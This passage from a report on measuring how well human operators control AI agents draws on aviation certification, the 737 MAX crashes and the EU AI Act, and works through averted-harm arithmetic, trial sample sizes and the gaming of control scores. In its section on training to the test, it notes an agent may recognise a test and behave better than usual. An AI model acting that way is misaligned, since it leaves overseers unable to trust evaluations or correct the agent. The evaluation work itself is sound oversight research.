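7. Repeat the same tasks and planted events without an operator, and compare the mailboxes at the end. Count the ordinary work completed as well as the harm.

The evaluator may have to script some of the agent's mistakes, because an agent that has lost a rule doesn't always break it. Scripted mistakes show how operators respond, but the evaluator still needs unscripted runs to find out how often the agent makes mistakes on its own. Participants should know that they are in a study but not what it tests, and the evaluator should explain the planted events afterwards.

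A planted event should also include everything that would accompany the real one. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed all 346 people on board. In both, wrong sensor readings caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots had switches that could cut off the electric motor MCAS was using, and Boeing had assumed they would recognise the problem and follow the procedure for it.

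NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator. Boeing moved the tail surface as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The same sensor fault had also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed.

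The switches worked for the crew that had the same fault on the flight before the first crash. They cut off the motor and trimmed the aircraft by hand until they landed. The crew in the second crash apparently used the switches too, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down. Recorded data suggest that the switches were back on when MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. An evaluator who planted only a wrong deletion, without the alerts, messages and half-finished work that would accompany it, could overestimate operators in the same way.

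The last step of the protocol might produce results like these invented ones, for 500 planted mistakes and 1,000 ordinary tasks in each group:

| | Nobody supervises | An operator supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes that end in harm | 450 | 420 |
| Harm caused by interventions | 0 | 6 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 900 | 870 |

Without an operator, the agent corrects 50 of the mistakes itself. Operators stop another 30 from causing harm, but they cause harm six times, for example by stopping the agent halfway through moving a folder. The net benefit is 24 fewer cases of harm, but 30 tasks are left unfinished as a result of the operators' involvement. The net benefit would be negative if operators overruled a good agent the way the students in the factory experiment overruled the strong classifier.

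### From noticing a danger to averting it

The share of dangerous actions that operators avert is the product of three others:

Share averted = share noticed × share of those that get the right response × share of those responses that come in time

Suppose operators notice 13.6 percent of dangerous actions, respond correctly to 80 percent of the ones they notice, and make 60 percent of those correct responses in time. They then avert 0.136 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 6.5 percent, of dangerous actions. The 13.6 percent comes from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, but the 80 and 60 percent are assumptions.

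Using 13.6 percent as the share noticed is also a simplification, because those testers were answering permission prompts, where refusing a command prevents the harm immediately. The full chain applies to an agent that acts without asking, and people might notice its actions more or less often than the testers refused commands.

Even so, the calculation shows that, for this agent, a better way to draw operators' attention to danger would help much more than a faster stop button. If every response were correct and in time, operators would still avert only 13.6 percent of the dangerous actions. If they noticed every dangerous action and the assumed figures stayed the same, they would avert 48 percent.

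The calculation is exact only if each percentage comes from the cases that passed the previous step. Evaluators will be tempted to take the three figures from separate tests instead. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) similarly warn against multiplying the reliabilities of several AI agents without evidence that their failures are independent.

Suppose half of the dangerous actions are conspicuous but fast, such as deleting a whole folder, and half are subtle but slow, such as misfiling messages one at a time. Operators notice 25 percent of the fast ones and 2.2 percent of the slow ones, which averages 13.6 percent. Their correct responses come in time for 30 percent of the fast ones and 90 percent of the slow ones, which averages 60 percent. Operators then avert about 3.8 percent of the dangerous actions, instead of the 6.5 percent that the averages would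 give, because they mostly notice the fast actions, which they usually can't stop in time.

A single product also hides which part of control is failing. These two agents score almost the same but need different repairs:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions noticed | 13.6% | 80% |
| Right response, once noticed | 80% | 80% |
| In time, if the response is right | 60% | 10% |
| Dangerous actions averted | 6.5% | 6.4% |

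Agent A needs clearer warnings. Agent B's operators already see most of the danger, so its designers should delay risky actions or make the agent stop faster.

A profile of separate scores shows this difference but can make weak control look strong. For example, if six steps each succeed 90 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶). A developer can also advertise the best score and leave the worst in an appendix.

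Evaluators should therefore count directly how many planted dangers operators averted, and report the separate scores to explain that number. Both the count and the scores leave out dangers that the operator's rules prevented before the run. They also give a lost client contract the same weight as a lost newsletter unless the evaluator also records how serious each harm was.

### How many trials are enough

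If an operator stops the agent in every trial, the true failure rate may still be well above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n, although the exact value is lower for very small n.

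| Trials without a failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row is close to normal practice in aviation. GAMA recommends three to five crews for a certification test, in line with European guidance. If all five crews handle an event well, the result is still compatible with a failure rate of 45 percent among crews in general.

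A test with five crews is better at finding common problems than rare ones. If four in five crews would make a particular mistake, at least one of the five will almost certainly make it. If only one in ten would make it, there is a 59 percent chance that none of the five will. A designer can still learn a lot from five crews, but they are too few to give a reliable failure rate.

If none of 20 operators catches a deletion planted as a test, the true catch rate is probably below 14 percent. A small company can therefore find out in an afternoon that its operators have poor control over an agent, but it needs far longer to prove that they have good control.

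The trials also have to be independent. If ten operators do 30 trials each, the 300 results are not independent, because an operator who doesn't know the stop command will fail repeatedly. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. With ρ = 0.1, the 300 trials count as about 77 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 percent to about 4 percent. Recruiting 300 different operators would remove the dependence between one person's trials, but if they all faced the same planted event, the result would apply only to that event.

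When some trials fail, the uncertainty is easier to see. Anthropic's 143 refusals in 1,053 sessions give a 95 percent range of roughly 12 to 16 percent for the refusal rate, which is precise enough for most purposes. Measuring the difference an operator makes takes more work. An evaluator would need about 490 independent trials in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in harm from 90 to 84 percent of planted mistakes, as in the invented results above.

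Measuring rare mistakes by the agent requires a much larger sample. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent attempts a destructive action in fewer than one run in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs with no such attempt. This is achievable because software can do the runs without an operator. But if the developer replaces the model halfway through, the earlier runs may no longer count.

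### What certification and the law require

Aviation regulators already require evidence that people can use what a manufacturer installs in a cockpit. Europe adopted its rule, 25.1302, in 2007, and the United States adopted a very similar one in 2013. Under the US rule, eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, a manufacturer "must show" that trained crews can safely perform every task the equipment is meant for. The equipment must behave predictably, crews must be able to intervene, and, as far as practicable, the design must help them manage their mistakes.

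The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how to prove this in *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013). It recommends that displays show the crew what an automated system is doing, what it is trying to do and what it will do next, which is close to Wiener's list of pilots' questions. The crew should also get enough of an indication to notice an uncommanded mode change.

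A manufacturer can support its case with a comparison to an approved design, a description, an analysis, an evaluation or a test. An evaluation may use a mock-up or a simulator, but a test requires equipment that matches the final design, and an official attends it. For a simple, familiar feature, documents may be enough. For a new way of managing displays, the FAA does not accept analysis alone and recommends trying the new method in a simulator or in flight.

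The rule therefore requires proof that people can use a control, but that proof doesn't always have to come from a trial. The rule also doesn't require a calculated error rate, because the FAA acknowledges that no validated method can reliably predict how likely crew errors are. Regulators have also interpreted the rule differently, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew* (2018).

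The 737 MAX crashes exposed a related weakness in how assumptions about pilots are validated. Boeing made its assumptions in a separate safety assessment, and they were consistent with the rules and guidance for flight controls. After the crashes, the NTSB called for more robust ways to validate such assumptions. FlightGlobal's *EASA demands rigour in crew behaviour assumptions during aircraft certification* reports that EASA has also proposed a structured method for validating them.

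The closest legal equivalent for AI is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for problems, override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

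Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more than a stop button, because a button that nobody can use in time doesn't provide effective oversight. But it doesn't specify how a developer should prove that oversight is effective, or require a trial with representative operators. The Act does require testing of high-risk systems, but developers of most stand-alone systems can assess their own compliance. Technical standards may eventually call for such trials. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a system that meets the official standards will be presumed to comply.

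Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027, citing delays in preparing standards and in setting up national arrangements for assessing compliance. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 14 is in the second section.

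Many agents will remain outside Article 14 even then. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that tidies someone's private inbox would not. They also argue that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly, because developers intend agents to work largely without people.

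ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification from two international standards bodies, is about the controllability of AI systems. It covers whether people can observe a system's state, how control passes between the system and a person, what resources that transfer takes, and how to verify and validate controllability. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

| Requirement | Must a control exist? | Must someone prove that people can use it? |
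|---|---|---|
| Rule 25.1302 | Yes | Yes, for trained crews, by methods the regulator accepts |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | Oversight must be effective, but the article prescribes no trial with operators |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Yes, for those who adopt it | It covers verification and validation, but mainly of the system and the transfer of control |

### How far the comparison with aviation holds

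Pilots are licensed, and aircraft manufacturers can assume that crews have had training and passed checks on the equipment. Even so, EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* warns that it is often inappropriate to accept a design known to cause errors because training or procedures are expected to make up for it, as regulators have sometimes done. Designers of AI agents can't rely on training at all, because anyone can install an agent and give it access to their mailbox the same evening.

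Users of agents probably know less about their equipment than pilots do, but they don't necessarily have less control. An agent's operator can often pause the work for an hour without consequences, ask questions in ordinary language and restore a backup. The cockpit experiments show that training doesn't guarantee control, but we can't infer from them how much control untrained people have over a different kind of machine.

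An aircraft's modes are fixed and documented, so analysts can check every transition and decide which to test. But nobody can list all of an agent's modes, so evaluators can only sample from the possible trouble spots. They should keep adding events from real incidents and complaints to the test.

Aircraft software also changes slowly, and certification tests use equipment that matches the final design. Even this process can fail, as it did when Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016 and the hazard rating stayed the same after pilots reassessed the dangers in a simulator. An agent's developer may change its model, tools or default settings several times a year. Pan and colleagues argue that developers should document each change and retest whatever it affects, because the old evidence may no longer be valid.

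Repeating the full protocol after each update would be too expensive. Automated checks could cover whether the agent stays stopped and whether it still follows its rules after context compaction, so trials with operators could be kept for larger changes. A change that makes the agent more reliable also calls for new trials, even if the controls look the same, because operators may watch a more reliable agent less closely and the old catch rate could then be too high.

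Airlines have to report accidents and certain serious incidents, and investigators can usually recover a recording of the flight. Some laws require AI developers to report serious incidents, but most people whose agent deletes the wrong files don't have to tell anyone. For example, the public knows what an agent did to Summer Yue's inbox mainly because she posted about it.

More reports would help only if someone also recorded how much people used the agents. Pan and colleagues point to California, where companies testing automated cars report each time a car leaves autonomous mode and how many miles it has driven. They analysed 479 such events from four companies. One company's rate seemed to fall by about 2 percent a month, but the fall was not distinguishable from zero once they allowed for the counts varying more than they would by chance alone. Ten reported deletions could come from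 a dangerous agent or from a heavily used one, so developers would also need to publish a measure of use, such as the number of runs or tool calls.

These differences affect aviation's numbers much more than its methods.

| Aviation method that carries over | Aviation figure that does not |
|---|---|
| Planting events and recording the response | 16 of 20 pilots left out a step when asked how to abort a takeoff |
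| Checking whether people notice automatic changes | Pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of mode changes |
| Asking users about surprises | Roughly one surprise per hundred flights |
| Comparing the machine's states with the user's picture of them | About 25 modes to check |
| Testing with people like the real users | Three to five crews |

Aviation may soon need new measurements too. In its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), the US Federal Aviation Administration expects advances in computing and AI to bring highly complex systems and to change pilots' tasks and qualifications.

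### Training to the test

Once a control score helps sell an agent, developers will try to raise it. They could tune the agent to the published events, recruit experts as operators, or put a special warning on the one command that evaluators always plant. The agent may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

Some changes that developers make to score better on the test would also help users. For example, a developer might start showing users which instructions survived compaction because evaluators check for it. A higher score is misleading only if the improvement is limited to the events in the test. An evaluator can check for this by keeping some events secret and replacing them after use. If operators catch 80 percent of the published dangers but only 30 percent of equally difficult new ones, the published score is a poor measure of control in ordinary use.

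Someone other than the developer should choose the operators and the secret events. Aviation has a similar safeguard. GAMA notes that the certification authority normally has to approve the pilots and checks that the scenarios are adequate. Such checks cost money, and an evaluator who depends on the developer for access or payment may not be very independent.

An agent's awareness of being tested matters less for some steps than for others. In Anthropic's experiment, whether a tester noticed the dangerous command did not depend on how the agent behaved. Awareness matters more when the evaluator is testing whether the agent stops when told to or keeps to a correction. The evaluator needs to compare those results with logs from real use, with the users' permission.

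Scoring opposite errors together also makes cheating harder. An interface that scares people into refusing everything would raise the catch rate, but it would also block the harmless lookalikes. An agent that stops quickly but leaves files half-moved would score well on speed but badly on the state of the mailbox. The final comparison with unsupervised runs is probably the hardest score to manipulate, but a developer could still reduce harm by making the agent do very little.

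### Whether more control makes an agent less useful

Some kinds of control have drawbacks. Prompts interrupt people, delays slow the agent, and strict limits stop it from doing things the operator would have wanted. The protocol therefore counts how much ordinary work is completed, so that an agent can't score well by refusing most of it.

Suppose one agent finishes 100 tasks a week and lets two serious mistakes through. A version with tighter limits finishes 80 tasks a week and lets one through every two weeks. Each week, the tighter version finishes 20 fewer tasks and avoids 1.5 serious mistakes, so it is better if avoiding one is worth more than about 13 finished tasks. The faster version might suit someone sorting old newsletters but not a law firm.

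Other improvements cause little or no delay. A stop that also ends subagents does not slow ordinary work, and neither does a display that shows whether a rule is still in force. Khan's gate against late actions adds almost no delay.

People might also delegate tasks they now do themselves if they could predict an agent's actions and reverse its mistakes. A test that gives every operator the same tasks would not measure this benefit, so evaluators could also let people choose what to delegate and see whether their choices change after a few weeks.
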